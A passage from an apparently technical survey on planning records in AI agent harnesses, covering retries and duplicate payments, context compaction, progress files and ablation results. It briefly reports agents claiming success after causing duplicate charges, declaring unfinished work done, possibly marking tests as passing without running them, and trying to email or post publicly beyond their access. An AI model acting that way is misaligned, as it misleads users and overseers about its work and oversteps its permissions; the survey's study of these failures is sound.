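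With gpt-5-nano, re-planning clearly raised both the share of subgoals completed and the share of tasks completed. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained very little. The new plans were also less like the plans people had written:

| | Sentences, before | Sentences, after | PDDL, before | PDDL, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human steps with an exact match | 60.6% | 56.1% | 67.7% | 59.0% |
| Human steps missing from the plan | 4.2% | 4.0% | 2.2% | 14.5% |
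| Agent's steps that match no human step | 29.4% | 35.0% | 15.4% | 15.4% |

Aghzal and colleagues conclude that plans written after exploring the site are easier to carry out, even if they look less like human plans. Part of the rise in missing steps may come from the rules, since an agent that saves its old plan leaves out the steps it has already finished.

The experiment reports combined rates for saving and discarding, so it doesn't show that choosing between them is useful. Some of the gain may also come from the second attempt that re-planning gives the agent. A fairer comparison would give another group the same extra steps with the original plan.

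Even with a plan based on human annotations, gpt-5-nano completed only 36.4% of the tasks. About a third of its actions changed nothing on the page, so fixing many of its failures required a different action rather than a different plan.

### Repeating an action that already worked

Retrying, the simplest response to a failure, can do the most damage. Suppose an agent pays for headphones and the shop charges the card, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent sees the same timeout as if the payment had never reached the shop, and if it retries, the user pays twice.

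*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on business tasks, such as renewing a subscription, with and without a fault in which a change succeeds but its confirmation gets lost. Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of the runs without the fault. Of the tasks they completed without it, they also completed 46.7% when it occurred, with no missing or duplicate effects. With a simple rule that retries any failed call up to three times, 53% of runs produced a duplicate.

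Newer models did no better under the same rule. Gemini 3.8 Flash produced duplicates in 66% of runs and GLM-5.2 in 51%.

The timing of the fault matters. For four of the tasks, Sah and colleagues compared this retry rule with one that first checks whether the change has already happened. The table shows how often the two newer models recovered on tasks they could complete without the fault:

| When the fault occurs | Retry at once | Check, then retry |
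|---|---|---|
| Before the change begins | 77% | 77% |
| Partway through the change | 0% | 26% |
| After the change, before the confirmation | 43% | 75% |

Retrying is safe if the failed action changed nothing. Faults partway through an action are the hardest to recover from, because the agent has to clean up a half-finished change before it can continue. In one Git task, the interrupted command left a lock file that blocked the next attempt. Checking was useful only when the agent also had a way to make the repair. Sah and colleagues added the checking rule after their main study, and the sample was only four tasks.

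Checking also fails if the first request is slow. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves this by comparing two cases. In the first, the payment request is lost, and in the second, it is delayed and will arrive later. Until it arrives, every check shows no payment in both cases. An agent that always completes the purchase in the first case must eventually pay again. It therefore also pays again in the second case if the original request is slow enough, and the shop charges the card twice.

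Li tested nine recent models on simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. When told to do everything exactly once, the strongest models produced a duplicate in only 0.5% of episodes where the confirmation was lost, because they checked before retrying. In Sah and colleagues' test, the retry rule made that decision for the model, which probably explains most of the difference between the two results. But when the original request was still on its way, the same models in Li's test produced duplicates in 56% of episodes.

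An agent can avoid duplicates by attaching an idempotency key, a unique code, to a request. The service carries out at most one request per key, so the agent can safely retry with the same key. When every service accepted keys, agents used them in 98% of episodes, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they retried.

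Results from UndoBench agree. When every service honoured keys, the newer models recovered 97% of the time, with no duplicates.

A ledger can help by recording an unconfirmed payment, together with its key, as "outcome unknown" instead of "failed". Otherwise the user may not find out about a duplicate, since Li's agents reported success in 90% of the episodes in which they had caused one.

### Actions that an agent can't take back

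Some systems recover by undoing earlier steps. In the saga pattern, borrowed from databases, each step has a compensating action, such as a refund for a payment. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that restoring an agent's saved state does not undo its effects elsewhere. If an agent sends an email and the harness then restores its earlier files, the recipient still has the email. Fourney and colleagues recommend that agents learn which actions are hard to reverse and ask a person before taking them.

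Repeating an action that looks harmless can cause harm. The Magentic-One agents kept logging in to a misconfigured site until it suspended the account, and then tried to reset the password. They had no way to fix the configuration, so they should have stopped and reported the problem. In a few other cases, agents that needed help tried to email textbook authors or post on social media, but either they lacked the necessary access or people watching stopped them.

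### A false condition for trying again

An agent can also fail by waiting for something that will never happen. In one *OptionWorld* run, Qwen submitted a rent-review request on day 19 of the simulation. The office rejected it because the evidence did not match the required procedure. The rejection did not mention a companion entry, but Qwen guessed that another record was missing and saved the note "retry after a companion entry". On day 24, it reported that it had not retried because no such entry had arrived.

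The agent recorded a guess as a rule in its note and then followed it. In the same run, Qwen correctly waited for a daily quota to reset and tried again the next day, so it could handle a real condition. Recording the source of each condition, here "my guess" or "stated in the rejection", would have distinguished the guess from the real condition.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues also found 69 cases, mostly with Gemini, in which agents made the opposite mistake and repeated operations that had already succeeded. In one run, Gemini got confirmation on day 7 that an operation was complete and then reused the same authorisation on days 7, 9 and 13.

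Agents recovered much better when the response specified what to fix. In 99 cases, an office returned a request and named the field to correct while the agent still had enough time to act. Agents submitted an accepted follow-up in all 99 and resolved the problem in 91.

To test the effect of a false note directly, the researchers gave Qwen3-Max one that wrongly forbade it to contact someone. The model contacted the person in 5 of 60 trials. Rewording the note without changing its meaning raised this to 8, and correcting the note raised it to 60. When contact really was forbidden, the model never attempted it.

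## Carrying the record across full contexts and new sessions

An agent can act on a note, or correct a wrong one, only if the note is in its context. On a long task, the context window fills up and the harness has to shorten the history, which can remove the plan. Many tasks also take more than one session, and each session starts with an empty context.

### What happens to the plan when the window fills

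Suppose the agent working on the invoicing website wrote down its five steps in round 10, and the prompt reaches the limit in round 100. The result depends on what the harness does:

| What the harness does | What happens to the plan |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The next prompt is too long for the model, and the run usually stops with the plan unfinished. |
| Deletes old tool outputs | The agent still sees the list it wrote, and that it ran tests on the CSV function, but not whether they passed. |
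| Summarises the history | The plan survives only as far as the summary includes it. If the summary omits the user's decision against an Excel export, the agent may build one. |

Deleting outputs is safest when the agent can get them back. Manus, a general-purpose agent, drops the text of web pages and documents but keeps their URLs and file paths. It does this because nobody can reliably predict which observation will matter ten steps later, according to *Context Engineering for AI Agents* by Ji (2025), its chief scientist. But a decision the user made in conversation has no URL or file path, so the agent needs a copy of it in the record.

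Ji advises leaving failed actions in the context, because an agent that can't see them is more likely to repeat them. A summary that lists only completed work omits these failures, unless the record has a place for dead ends, as SuperBrowser's does.

A larger window only partly solves the problem. Schmid, in an article also called *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, says that a model with a million-token window often gets worse at around 256,000 tokens or earlier, and therefore advises developers to compact well before the hard limit. The plan then has to survive compaction even on tasks that would have fitted in the window.

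### Three ways to keep the plan in the prompt

The harness can store the record outside the conversation and attach the latest version to the prompt each turn, adding only the model's reply and the tool's output to the history. The prompt then contains only one copy of the record, and compaction can't alter the original. This avoids the build-up of old copies that made Zhang and colleagues' checklist expensive.

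The record's position in the prompt affects the price. Ji quotes Claude Sonnet's input price as $0.30 per million cached tokens and $3 per million uncached tokens. If a 1,000-token record sits before a 100,000-token history, changing the record means the history no longer matches the cache, and the round costs about $0.30, compared with about $0.03 if the record is at the end. Zhang and colleagues also got better results from text near the end of the prompt.

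The second way is to have the agent rewrite the plan so that a recent copy is always near the end of the context. Manus did this with a file called `todo.md`, which it created for complex tasks and updated after each step. A typical task took about 50 tool calls, enough for the agent to drift from its goal. Ji explains that the model is less likely to overlook goals at the end of the context than in the middle.

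Ji gives no measurements for this, but it is consistent with the gains Liu and colleagues got from repeating the plan and with the results of Zhang and colleagues' self-written ledger.

Schmid reports that rewriting the list used about 30% of the tokens in early versions of Manus, which Ji's post does not mention. Schmid recommends a separate planning agent that returns a structured plan, which the harness adds to the context only when the main agent needs it. This saves tokens, but the main agent no longer writes down its own progress, which may be part of why the list was useful.

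Newer models may also need less repetition. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) explains that earlier Claude models sometimes gave more attention to instructions at the end of the context than to those at the start. For its newer models, Anthropic removed repeated instructions and more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt, with no measurable loss on its coding tests.

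The third way is to keep the plan in files. Files survive compaction, a crash and the end of a session, but they help only if the agent reads them. A harness can combine this with either of the other methods by attaching the file to the prompt or by having the agent update it as it works.

### Anthropic's feature list and progress file

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, published in November 2025, describes a harness for building whole web applications over many sessions. Anthropic compares the problem to a software project staffed in shifts, where each engineer arrives with no memory of the previous shift. With compaction alone, Claude Opus 4.5 did not produce a professional-quality application when Anthropic gave it only a short request, such as to build a copy of the claude.ai website, and ran it in a loop across several context windows.

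The agent failed in two ways. It often tried to build everything at once and ran out of context partway through a feature, so in the next session it had to guess what had happened. Later in a project, it would start a new session, see that much of the application already worked, and declare the job done.

Anthropic's answer was to use a special prompt for the first session. This "initializer" session sets up files, and each later session makes a small amount of progress and updates them:

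| What the harness uses | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| A list of required features, all marked as failing at first | The agent builds too much at once, or stops because the application looks finished |
| `claude-progress.txt`, a log of what each session did | A new session has to guess what happened before |
| The history in Git, a program that saves versions of the code | A new session can't see what changed, or can't return to a working version |
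| `init.sh`, a setup script | Each session works out again how to start the application |
| A rule to leave tidy, documented code without major bugs | The next session spends its time on repairs |

The list for the claude.ai copy had over 200 features. An entry in the same format for the invoicing website might be:

```
{"category": "functional",
 "description": "User can export invoices as CSV",
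 "steps": ["Open the invoice page",
           "Click 'Export'",
           "Check that the file lists every invoice"],
 "passes": false}
```

This entry describes a test, so a new session can carry out the same steps and check whether the recorded value is correct. An entry in a todo list, such as "write the CSV export function", describes work, which an agent can finish without producing something that works for the user. However, nothing in the format of the test entry stops an agent from changing `false` to `true` without running the steps.

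The list is deliberately kept in JSON. Anthropic's prompting guide for its Claude 4 models recommends JSON for test results and task status, and ordinary text for progress notes. It also suggests warning the model that removing or editing tests is unacceptable. According to ZenML, a software company that summarised the November post, the agent was less likely to alter or delete entries in JSON.

The guide recommends what a new session should do first:

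1. Check which folder it is in, and stay within that folder.
2. Read the progress notes, the list of tests and the Git log.
3. Run through a basic test of the whole application before starting on a new feature.

The agent needs the third step because the first two only show it what earlier sessions recorded. If the notes list the login page as working but the login test fails, the agent finds the problem before it builds anything that depends on the login.

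### What Anthropic later removed

By March 2026 Anthropic had dropped one part of this design, the context resets in which a new agent starts from an empty window and a written handover. Rajasekaran (2026), in *Harness design for long-running application development*, explains that the original harness used resets mainly because Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to wrap up its work too early as it approached what it took to be its context limit. Anthropic calls this habit "context anxiety".

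Compaction didn't keep the agent from ending work early, because the same agent continued with a shortened history. A reset did, but it used more tokens, added delay and made the harness more complicated. Anthropic's prompting guide suggests a simpler measure: tell the model that the harness will compact its context automatically, so it should not stop early. Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped ending work early, and Rajasekaran replaced the resets with one continuous session and automatic compaction.

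The new harness had three agents. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. The planner left out detailed technical choices because a mistake in them would spread to all later work. A generator wrote the code, and an evaluator clicked through the running application to look for faults. Before each sprint (a block of work on one feature), the generator and evaluator agreed in a file on what would count as finished.

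| Component | 2025 harness | 2026, with Opus 4.5 | 2026, with Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context resets | Yes | No | No |
| Work on one feature at a time | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agent that expands the request | Initializer | Planner | Planner |
| Separate evaluator | No | After each sprint | After the build |

Rajasekaran compared the Opus 4.5 version of the harness with a single agent on one request, for a program that lets users make retro video games. The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the harness took 6 hours and cost $200. The single agent's game did not respond to the keyboard or mouse. The harness's game was playable, although one level had a wall too high to jump over.

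Each setup ran once, and the same person built the harness and judged the results. The planner had also expanded the request to 16 features, so some of the extra money paid for a larger program. A fairer test would have given the single agent the planner's specification and let it spend $200.

With Opus 4.6, the generator worked for over two hours without sprints. The task this time was to build a music production program, and the whole run took about four hours and cost $124, according to the Anthropic post. The model and the task also changed, so the $76 difference in cost can't be attributed to removing sprints alone.

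The evaluator remained useful. It found that the record button in the music program switched on and off but did not capture any sound. Rajasekaran had to rewrite its instructions several times before it was strict enough, because in early runs it found real faults, then rated them as minor and approved the work anyway.

Rajasekaran argues that each part of a harness encodes an assumption about what the model can't do alone, and that these assumptions go out of date. This applies to plan files too. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Code's planning mode had relied heavily on plain-text plan files, and that its newest models can work from richer references, such as a detailed test suite. A test suite has an advantage over a plan as a record because a later session can run it as well as read it.

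### StateHarness

Anthropic's posts describe what worked for its own engineers. Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *StateHarness*, tested a more elaborate set of files on benchmarks. They added it to Claude Code and compared it with Claude Code alone, using Claude Sonnet 5 in both cases. The agent maintains four records, and the harness builds a short brief from them:

| Record | What it holds |
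|---|---|
| Task state | The starting situation and a current focus of at most 200 characters |
| Event log | Findings, edits, test results and decisions, with reasons |
| Relation notes | Other code, tests and documents that a change may affect |
| Procedure guidance | Methods that have failed, marked to use, verify or avoid |
| Working brief | The current focus, recent events, relevant guidance and warnings |

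The harness copies entries into the brief by fixed rules rather than using a model to summarise them. After three edits or three test runs, it reminds the agent to update its records. If the agent hasn't looked at the brief for 25 tool calls, the harness sends it to the agent. When the agent is about to change how other code calls a function, the harness searches the project for places that may also need to change.

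Old events drop out of the brief but stay in the log, and a stall detector can trigger their recovery. Zou and colleagues construct an example in which an agent adds a required argument to a function that loads settings. The agent updates one caller and notes that a second, a command-line program, still needs checking. Further edits push that note out of the brief. The agent then rereads the same file repeatedly, which triggers a separate diagnostic session. That session reads the full log, finds the unchecked caller and adds a warning to the brief.

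Zou and colleagues used three benchmarks. They chained together tasks from RefactorBench, in which the agent restructures code across several files. They ran five tasks from Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench, which gives partial credit on long command-line tasks. In *ChainSWE* (2026), an agent fixes a series of related bugs in one project, and the code is not reset between them, so earlier mistakes can affect later fixes. Zou and colleagues also ran LongHorizon-Harness, which divides the work among a manager, executors and an auditor, on two of the three benchmarks.

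| Measure | Claude Code | StateHarness | LongHorizon-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefactorBench, chains completed | 29.4% | 35.3% | not run |
| RefactorBench, cleanup checks passed | 87.0% | 95.4% | not run |
| Five long terminal tasks, average reward | 0.427 | 0.576 | 0.525 |
| ChainSWE, bugs fixed | 35.1% | 39.5% | 32.5% |
| ChainSWE, working tests broken | 16 | 23 | 47 |
| ChainSWE, leftover inconsistencies | 60 | 43 | 69 |

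The samples are small. The RefactorBench percentages correspond to 5 and 6 completed chains out of 17, and the ChainSWE percentages correspond to 40 and 45 bugs out of 114. The ChainSWE gap could easily be due to chance. The rise in broken tests from 16 to 23 could easily be chance too, especially since a single bad edit can break many tests.

On the five terminal tasks, StateHarness scored higher on four and tied on the fifth. About two-fifths of the total gain came from one task, which required the agent to write code that passed its own tests with at least 90% branch coverage. The agent's first version passed 435 tests but reached only 85.9% coverage. The agent recorded the gap, worked on the largest uncovered parts and reached 98.6%.

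The clearest gain was 8.4 points on the cleanup checks, which test whether the agent also updated imports, calls and documentation elsewhere in the project. Checks on the requested change itself rose by only 1.3 points. A record of affected files should help most with cleanup, but the search for affected code could produce the same gain without a stored record, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

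On RefactorBench, StateHarness used 29% more recorded tokens than Claude Code and took 38% longer. On ChainSWE, it used 42% more and took 28% longer. The token counts leave out part of the diagnostic sessions. LongHorizon-Harness used nearly six times as many recorded tokens as StateHarness on ChainSWE.

None of these experiments tests whether a record helps a new session. Each run started with empty records, and on ChainSWE the agent received all the bugs in a chain in one request and worked through them in one session. The results show only how well a plan stays usable during a long run, which is one of the two purposes of Anthropic's files.

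The agent also didn't always fix the problems it recorded. In one terminal task, it had to reproduce the results of a paper on data compression. It got 56.67 and 56.63 bits per value where the targets were 57.50 and 56.75. It recorded the mismatch, noted that the program might need more adjustment, and stopped.

### Plan files that developers commit

Some developers save an agent's plan in the project itself, where colleagues and later agents can read it. Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues searched 36,710 open-source GitHub projects for plans in the folders that Cursor, Claude Code and Gemini might use (*An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, 2026). They found 85 files in ten projects, with an average length of 876 words. The longest file had 901 lines.

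| Information | Files that contain it, of 85 |
|---|---|
| Implementation steps | 54 |
| Files and locations to change | 46 |
| Tests and checks | 40 |
| Project context | 29 |
| Architecture and design | 26 |
| Constraints and decisions | 21 |
| Tools and build settings | 20 |
| Analysis and findings | 18 |
| Breakdown into tasks | 13 |

One plan for moving a WordPress plugin's automated tests to a new service lists the stages and files involved, and requires the agent to show that the new tests work before it removes the old ones. Fewer than half of the plans contain a section on tests or checks, so a later session often has no stated way to confirm that the work is finished.

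Developers revised only seven of these 85 files after the commit (a saved change to the project) that added them. The files mostly record what someone intended at the start, without the progress that a ledger would include.

The sample is weak evidence about developers in general. One Salesforce project contains 66 of the files, and one person contributed 64 of those. Abubakar and colleagues also searched only three specific folders, and many developers probably keep their plans on their own computers. The study does not test whether projects with plans turn out better.

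### Stale and wrong notes

A plan that nobody updates becomes wrong as the code changes. A new session is particularly vulnerable, because its context lacks the earlier work that explains why the plan was once correct. Lecture slides on coding agents from UT Austin advise deleting obsolete notes, since stale instructions mislead every later session.

In one ChainSWE run, an agent's note became outdated within a session. The agent was fixing a series of bugs in sqlglot, a program that translates between database languages, and had recorded that the tests for related languages passed. It then changed code that those languages share. The harness had told it to rerun the tests for any files it modified, and a test for the Databricks language now failed. The agent undid the broad change and made a narrower one that broke nothing. Claude Code on its own made a similar broad change but ran only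 the tests for the bug it was fixing, and its patch broke ten other tests.

In the measured cases, researchers planted the errors, so the notes were wrong from the start. Zhang and colleagues' corrupted records and the false prohibition in *OptionWorld* show how much damage one wrong note can do, but not how often agents leave such notes for their successors.

Even a low error rate can matter when the feature list is long. Suppose an agent has marked 200 features as passing, but two of them (1%) are broken. The agent has no reason to revisit those two in later sessions, because it picks its work from the features marked as failing. If it also rechecks five randomly chosen passing features per session, it has a 2.5% chance of testing a particular broken feature in each session, and only about a 40% chance of having tested it after 20 sessions. Running an automated test for every feature at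 the start of each session would find both in the next session.

StateHarness's built-in checks don't solve this. They can stop the agent from erasing old log entries and flag entries in the wrong format, but they can't verify whether an entry is true. For facts about code, a harness could store the current Git commit with each entry. If the relevant files have changed since that commit, the agent would know to check the entry again before relying on it.

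## Testing a ledger by taking it away

Keeping a ledger accurate takes tokens, tool calls and extra software, so a developer needs to know whether the agent does better with one. The most direct test is an ablation, but a badly designed one can be misleading.

### Designing the test

Comparing a complete system that has a ledger with one that doesn't won't show whether the ledger helps, because the systems also differ in their tools, prompts and limits. The best harness can also depend on the model. Fan and colleagues cite a comparison of open-source harnesses in which Claude Opus 4.5 did best with OpenHands and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best with SWE-agent.

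An ablation can remove more than the ledgers. *Magentic-One*'s ablation also took out planning, loop detection and instructions. An ablation can also remove too little, for example by taking away the todo tool but leaving the instruction to keep the list up to date. The agent may then waste steps trying to follow that instruction.

Both versions attempt the same tasks, so a researcher can compare them task by task. Suppose an agent passes 64 of 100 tasks with a ledger and 54 without it:

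| | Passed without the ledger | Failed without the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with the ledger | 50 | 14 |
| Failed with the ledger | 4 | 32 |

McNemar's test ignores the 82 tasks that had the same outcome both times and uses only the other 18. If the ledger made no difference, each of those 18 would be equally likely to land on either side, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4, in either direction, is

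p = 2 × [C(18,0) + C(18,1) + C(18,2) + C(18,3) + C(18,4)] / 2¹⁸ = 2 × 4,048 / 262,144 ≈ 0.03,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks out of n. This is below the usual threshold of 0.05. But the same totals could also come from 30 tasks that the agent passed only with the ledger and 20 that it passed only without it. In that case p is about 0.20, so a study should report how often the two versions disagreed as well as their success rates.

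A study that tests several models has several chances of a lucky result. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure corrects for this by ranking the p-values from m tests and comparing the k-th smallest with 0.05 × k/m. With four models, a p-value of 0.03 would not count as significant if the other three were much larger, because the threshold for the smallest is 0.0125.

Repeating the runs matters because an agent's results vary even when nothing changes. When Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3 three times with SWE-agent's standard plan, the outcome differed between runs on 177 of the 500 issues. This random variation doesn't favour either version, but it adds to the issues that only one version solves, in both directions, and so makes a real effect harder to see.

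A ledger could also halve the length of a run without changing the success rate, so success rates alone would not show the benefit. One measure that reflects both is the cost per solved task, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successes. *HarnessPro* (2026), which describes an automatic method for improving harnesses, reports it as "cost-of-pass".

### Switching the plan off in one harness

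Fan and colleagues ran the most careful test of this kind, using the harness whose stall detector appeared in an earlier section. Its planning component has four parts:

- an instruction to start any task of about three or more steps by writing a todo list
- a reminder on the first turn if the model has no list yet
- an `update_plan` tool, which replaces the whole list each time
- a copy of the current list, which the harness shows before every turn without adding it to the history

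Turning planning off removes all four and changes nothing else. The model can still plan in its reasoning, so the experiment measures the effect of a written list that the harness keeps repeating, not the effect of planning in general.

The researchers tested Mistral-Medium-3.5 and three sizes of Nemotron-3, NVIDIA's open model family (30, 120 and 550 billion parameters). Each model attempted the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified and the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 once per setting, with a limit of 300 steps.

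| Benchmark and model | Success without plan | Success with plan | Cost per task without plan | Cost per task with plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SWE-bench Verified** | | | | |
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6% | 25.2% | $0.02 | $0.09 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6% | 44.0% | $0.25 | $0.34 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8% | 65.8% | $3.31 | $2.33 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 69.0% | 68.6% | $4.65 | $3.14 |
| **Terminal-Bench 2.1** | | | | |
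| Nemotron-3 30B | 9.0% | 13.5% | $0.08 | $0.14 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 28.1% | 28.1% | $0.38 | $0.28 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 46.1% | 44.9% | $2.52 | $2.43 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 39.3% | 37.1% | $3.71 | $2.22 |

The plan nearly doubled the smallest model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, the only statistically significant difference in success in the table. It also made each run about four times as expensive and raised the cost per solved issue from roughly $0.15 to $0.36. A developer who can reliably check the results might do better to spend that money on several attempts without a plan, but Fan and colleagues did not test this.

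The plan mainly saved money for the two strongest models. On SWE-bench Verified, it cut the cost of a run by 30% for Nemotron-3 550B and 32% for Mistral. The cost per solved issue fell from $4.88 to $3.54 for Nemotron-3 550B and from $6.74 to $4.58 for Mistral.

In the six comparisons with the three larger models, the plan lowered the success rate five times and made no difference once. Each drop is small enough to be chance, but together they suggest that the plan may slightly reduce success. The true reduction could also be larger. For example, if Nemotron-3 550B had different outcomes with and without the plan on 80 of the 500 issues, the 95% interval for its 2-point drop would run from a loss of about 5.5 points to a gain of 1.5.

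Terminal-Bench, with 89 tasks, is too small to detect small differences reliably. If the two versions disagreed on 20 tasks, one would have to win at least 15 of them for a p-value below 0.05, a gap of 11 percentage points. The smallest model gained four tasks there, solving 12 instead of 8.

### Why the plan lengthened some runs and shortened others

To explain these results, Fan and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each turn of the SWE-bench runs by its purpose, such as finding the relevant code, fixing it or verifying the fix. On a sample of runs that three people also labelled, the model's labels matched theirs about 94% of the time.

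| Model | Median turns without plan | Median turns with plan | Runs with no edit, without plan | Runs with no edit, with plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 5 | 40 | 68.6% | 27.8% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 27 | 33 | 15.6% | 24.4% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 108 | 74 | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68 | 53 | 2.0% | 1.2% |

Without a plan, the smallest model usually stopped almost immediately, and 58.4% of its runs ended while it was still looking for the bug. The plan kept it working long enough to try a fix, probably because a list with unfinished items, shown before every turn, always gave it something to do next.

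A single line telling the model to keep going until it has edited the code might have the same effect. The ablation removes the list and the instructions together, so it can't separate their effects. A control group given a fixed reminder of the same length, with no list, would help.

With a plan, Nemotron-3 120B fixed 13 fewer issues than it did without one, and more of its runs ended without an edit.

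Without a plan, the two strongest models instead kept verifying a patch long after writing it, and most of the turns that the plan saved were spent on this. Fan and colleagues call this extra verification redundant because success barely changed. But if the plan really caused Nemotron-3 550B to lose ten fixes, some of those checks were useful. The plan saved about $490 over the 500 issues, or $49 for each lost fix, which many companies would consider a bad trade.

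On Terminal-Bench, the plan kept some runs from ending too early and others from going on too long. The cost depended on the balance between these effects, rising by 75% for the smallest model and falling by about 40% for Mistral.

Fan and colleagues also tested ways of shortening the history when it fills the context window. Compared with letting the run fail, shortening it raised the success rate on SWE-bench Verified by an average of 35.7 points with a 32,000-token window but only 2.7 points with 128,000 tokens. On Terminal-Bench, the gains were 9.5 and 2.8 points. The method that was cheapest on average deleted old tool outputs first and summarised the history only if that wasn't enough. Giving the models a tool to retrieve the deleted outputs did not raise the success rate, because they rarely used it.

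The researchers tested the plan only with the 128,000-token window. Only 8.7% of the SWE-bench runs would have overflowed that window if the harness had never shortened the history. A plan that the harness stores separately should be most useful when the history is often cut, so the experiment may understate the plan's value on longer tasks or with smaller windows.

### Todo tools that are off by default

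Companies that sell coding agents have started to remove ledgers from the default setup. In the release notes for 14 August, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Code would no longer offer its todo and task tools by default on Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Fable 5, Mythos 5 and newer models. Developers can switch the tools back on for these models, and they remain on by default for Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models.

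Anthropic says in its documentation that newer models keep track of multi-step work without a written list. It advises developers to turn on the task-list tools only if their own software reads the tool calls to log the agent's activity or display its progress.

Anthropic can test its own models far more thoroughly than outsiders can, so its decision is evidence that the tools no longer help enough to justify keeping them in Claude Code. But the documentation includes no measurements, and the decision is weak evidence about other companies' models. It also does not show that the newer models work without any plan. According to *Claude Code v2.1.233 Major Update* (Ishikawa, 2026), Claude now explains its plan in ordinary sentences instead. That text stays in the transcript, where compaction can remove it.

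Ishikawa also compared one task with and without the tools:

| | With todo tools | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 7 | 5 |
| Output tokens | 2,286 | 1,373 |
| Cost | $0.405 | $0.323 |

The 20% saving comes from ten tool calls that only created or updated tasks. The test covered a single short task, and the figures don't measure whether the quality of the work changed. Ishikawa's employer also resells Anthropic's products.

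Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (April 2026) explains that the first version of Claude Code had a todo list because the model lost track without one. The model still forgot its tasks, so the harness reminded it every five turns. As the models improved, the reminders made Claude stick to the list when it should have changed course. Anthropic then replaced the list with the Task tools, which let several agents share work and record which tasks depend on others. In August, it turned those tools off by default for its newer models.

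Liu and colleagues also repeated a plan every five steps, and all four of their models fixed more issues. The result may differ because their plan listed general phases, such as reproducing the bug, which rarely go out of date. A todo list names particular changes, and the agent may discover halfway through that one of them is wrong. Their models were also weaker than those Anthropic had in mind.

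OpenAI made a similar change two weeks after Anthropic. Vaughan (2026) reports that Codex CLI v0.152.0 turns off `update_plan` by default and removes the planning guidance from its standard prompts. This is nearly the same change that Fan and colleagues tested in their ablation, but it has no published results.

Vaughan, who blogs independently of OpenAI, says the trouble was that the tool competed with project trackers, as described earlier. The model sometimes updated its own plan, sometimes the tracker and sometimes both. He still recommends turning the tool on for long interactive sessions without a tracker, because the plan survives compaction and a developer can watch it. Codex still records whether the overall goal is active, paused or complete.

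In its developer guide, OpenAI recommends removing prompts that ask the model to announce a plan or give status updates, because such prompts can make it stop before the work is done. The likely cause is that a message to the user can end the agent loop. Recording a plan with a tool call keeps the loop running, so the advice does not apply to it. Nemotron-3 30B worked for longer when it had to record its plan this way.

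### Stronger models and longer tasks

Fan and colleagues tested none of today's strongest models, and their runs lasted at most 300 steps. Several other 2026 experiments use stronger models or longer tasks, but they remove something other than a ledger.

Two of them remove the planning agent. *HarnessPro* tests GPT-5.5 in Codex with and without a separate planner agent. In one configuration, removing the planner lowered success on SWE-bench Pro from 79.0% to 73.0% and raised the average cost per task from $1.26 to $1.42, or from about $1.59 to $1.95 per solved task.

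*AblateCell* (2026) describes an agent that runs ablations on published computer models of biological cells, rerunning each model and then removing its parts one at a time. When the developers merged the agent's planner and executor into a single agent, success fell from 88.9% to 65.4% and the cost rose from $6.30 to $9.80. They attribute the extra cost to repeated trial and error.

In both cases planning saved money, as it did for the stronger models in Fan and colleagues' study, but here it also raised success. This may be because a separate planner provides more than a written list, since it works in its own context and writes the plan in a model call that does nothing else. AblateCell's developers attribute part of their drop to the single agent's trouble managing its context, which a todo list would not necessarily fix.

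Experiments on context management have a similar problem. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) tests a desktop agent called openJiuwen by removing one mechanism at a time. The largest drop came from changing how the agent manages its state and context. On 93 tasks that involve several applications, it lost 6.6 percentage points when the harness kept only the latest screenshot and 5.5 points when it kept all of them. The researchers ran each configuration once, so a gap of about six tasks could be chance. They also tested each mechanism only on the kinds of task where it comes into play, which makes an effect easier to detect but overstates the mechanism's benefit across all tasks.

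*System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports that organising work into a stack of subtasks reduced the text that the model reread from its cache by 25% and the cost of coding tasks by 8%. However, the agent made 9% more tool calls because it had to fetch information that the harness had dropped. A ledger that held the right facts might avoid some of those calls.

At Anthropic, Rajasekaran first tried to simplify the application-building harness by cutting many parts at once. The results got worse, and it was hard to tell which parts had mattered. Removing one part at a time worked better and led to the version without sprints. Anthropic kept the planner because without it the agent started building immediately and produced an application with fewer features. The separate evaluator was useful only for work that the model could not yet do reliably alone. These are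 one engineer's judgements from a few expensive runs, so they are weaker evidence than a paired test. However, they come from much longer tasks.

*3D GameDev Arena* (2026) measures how well current agents stay on task while they plan, build and test large browser games. The agents kept working towards the requested game 96% to 100% of the time. In the last quarter of the largest tasks, gpt-6.1-sol followed its original plan 91.4% of the time, down from 100% at the start. Nearly all of the off-plan work still served the goal, and it was typically off-plan because it involved features approved after the plan was written.

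This supports the claim that newer models don't lose track of long tasks. But the agents in this benchmark wrote a plan before they started coding, so the result doesn't show how they would do without one. It does show that a harness shouldn't hold an agent to its first plan late in a long run.

### Do agents still need a ledger?

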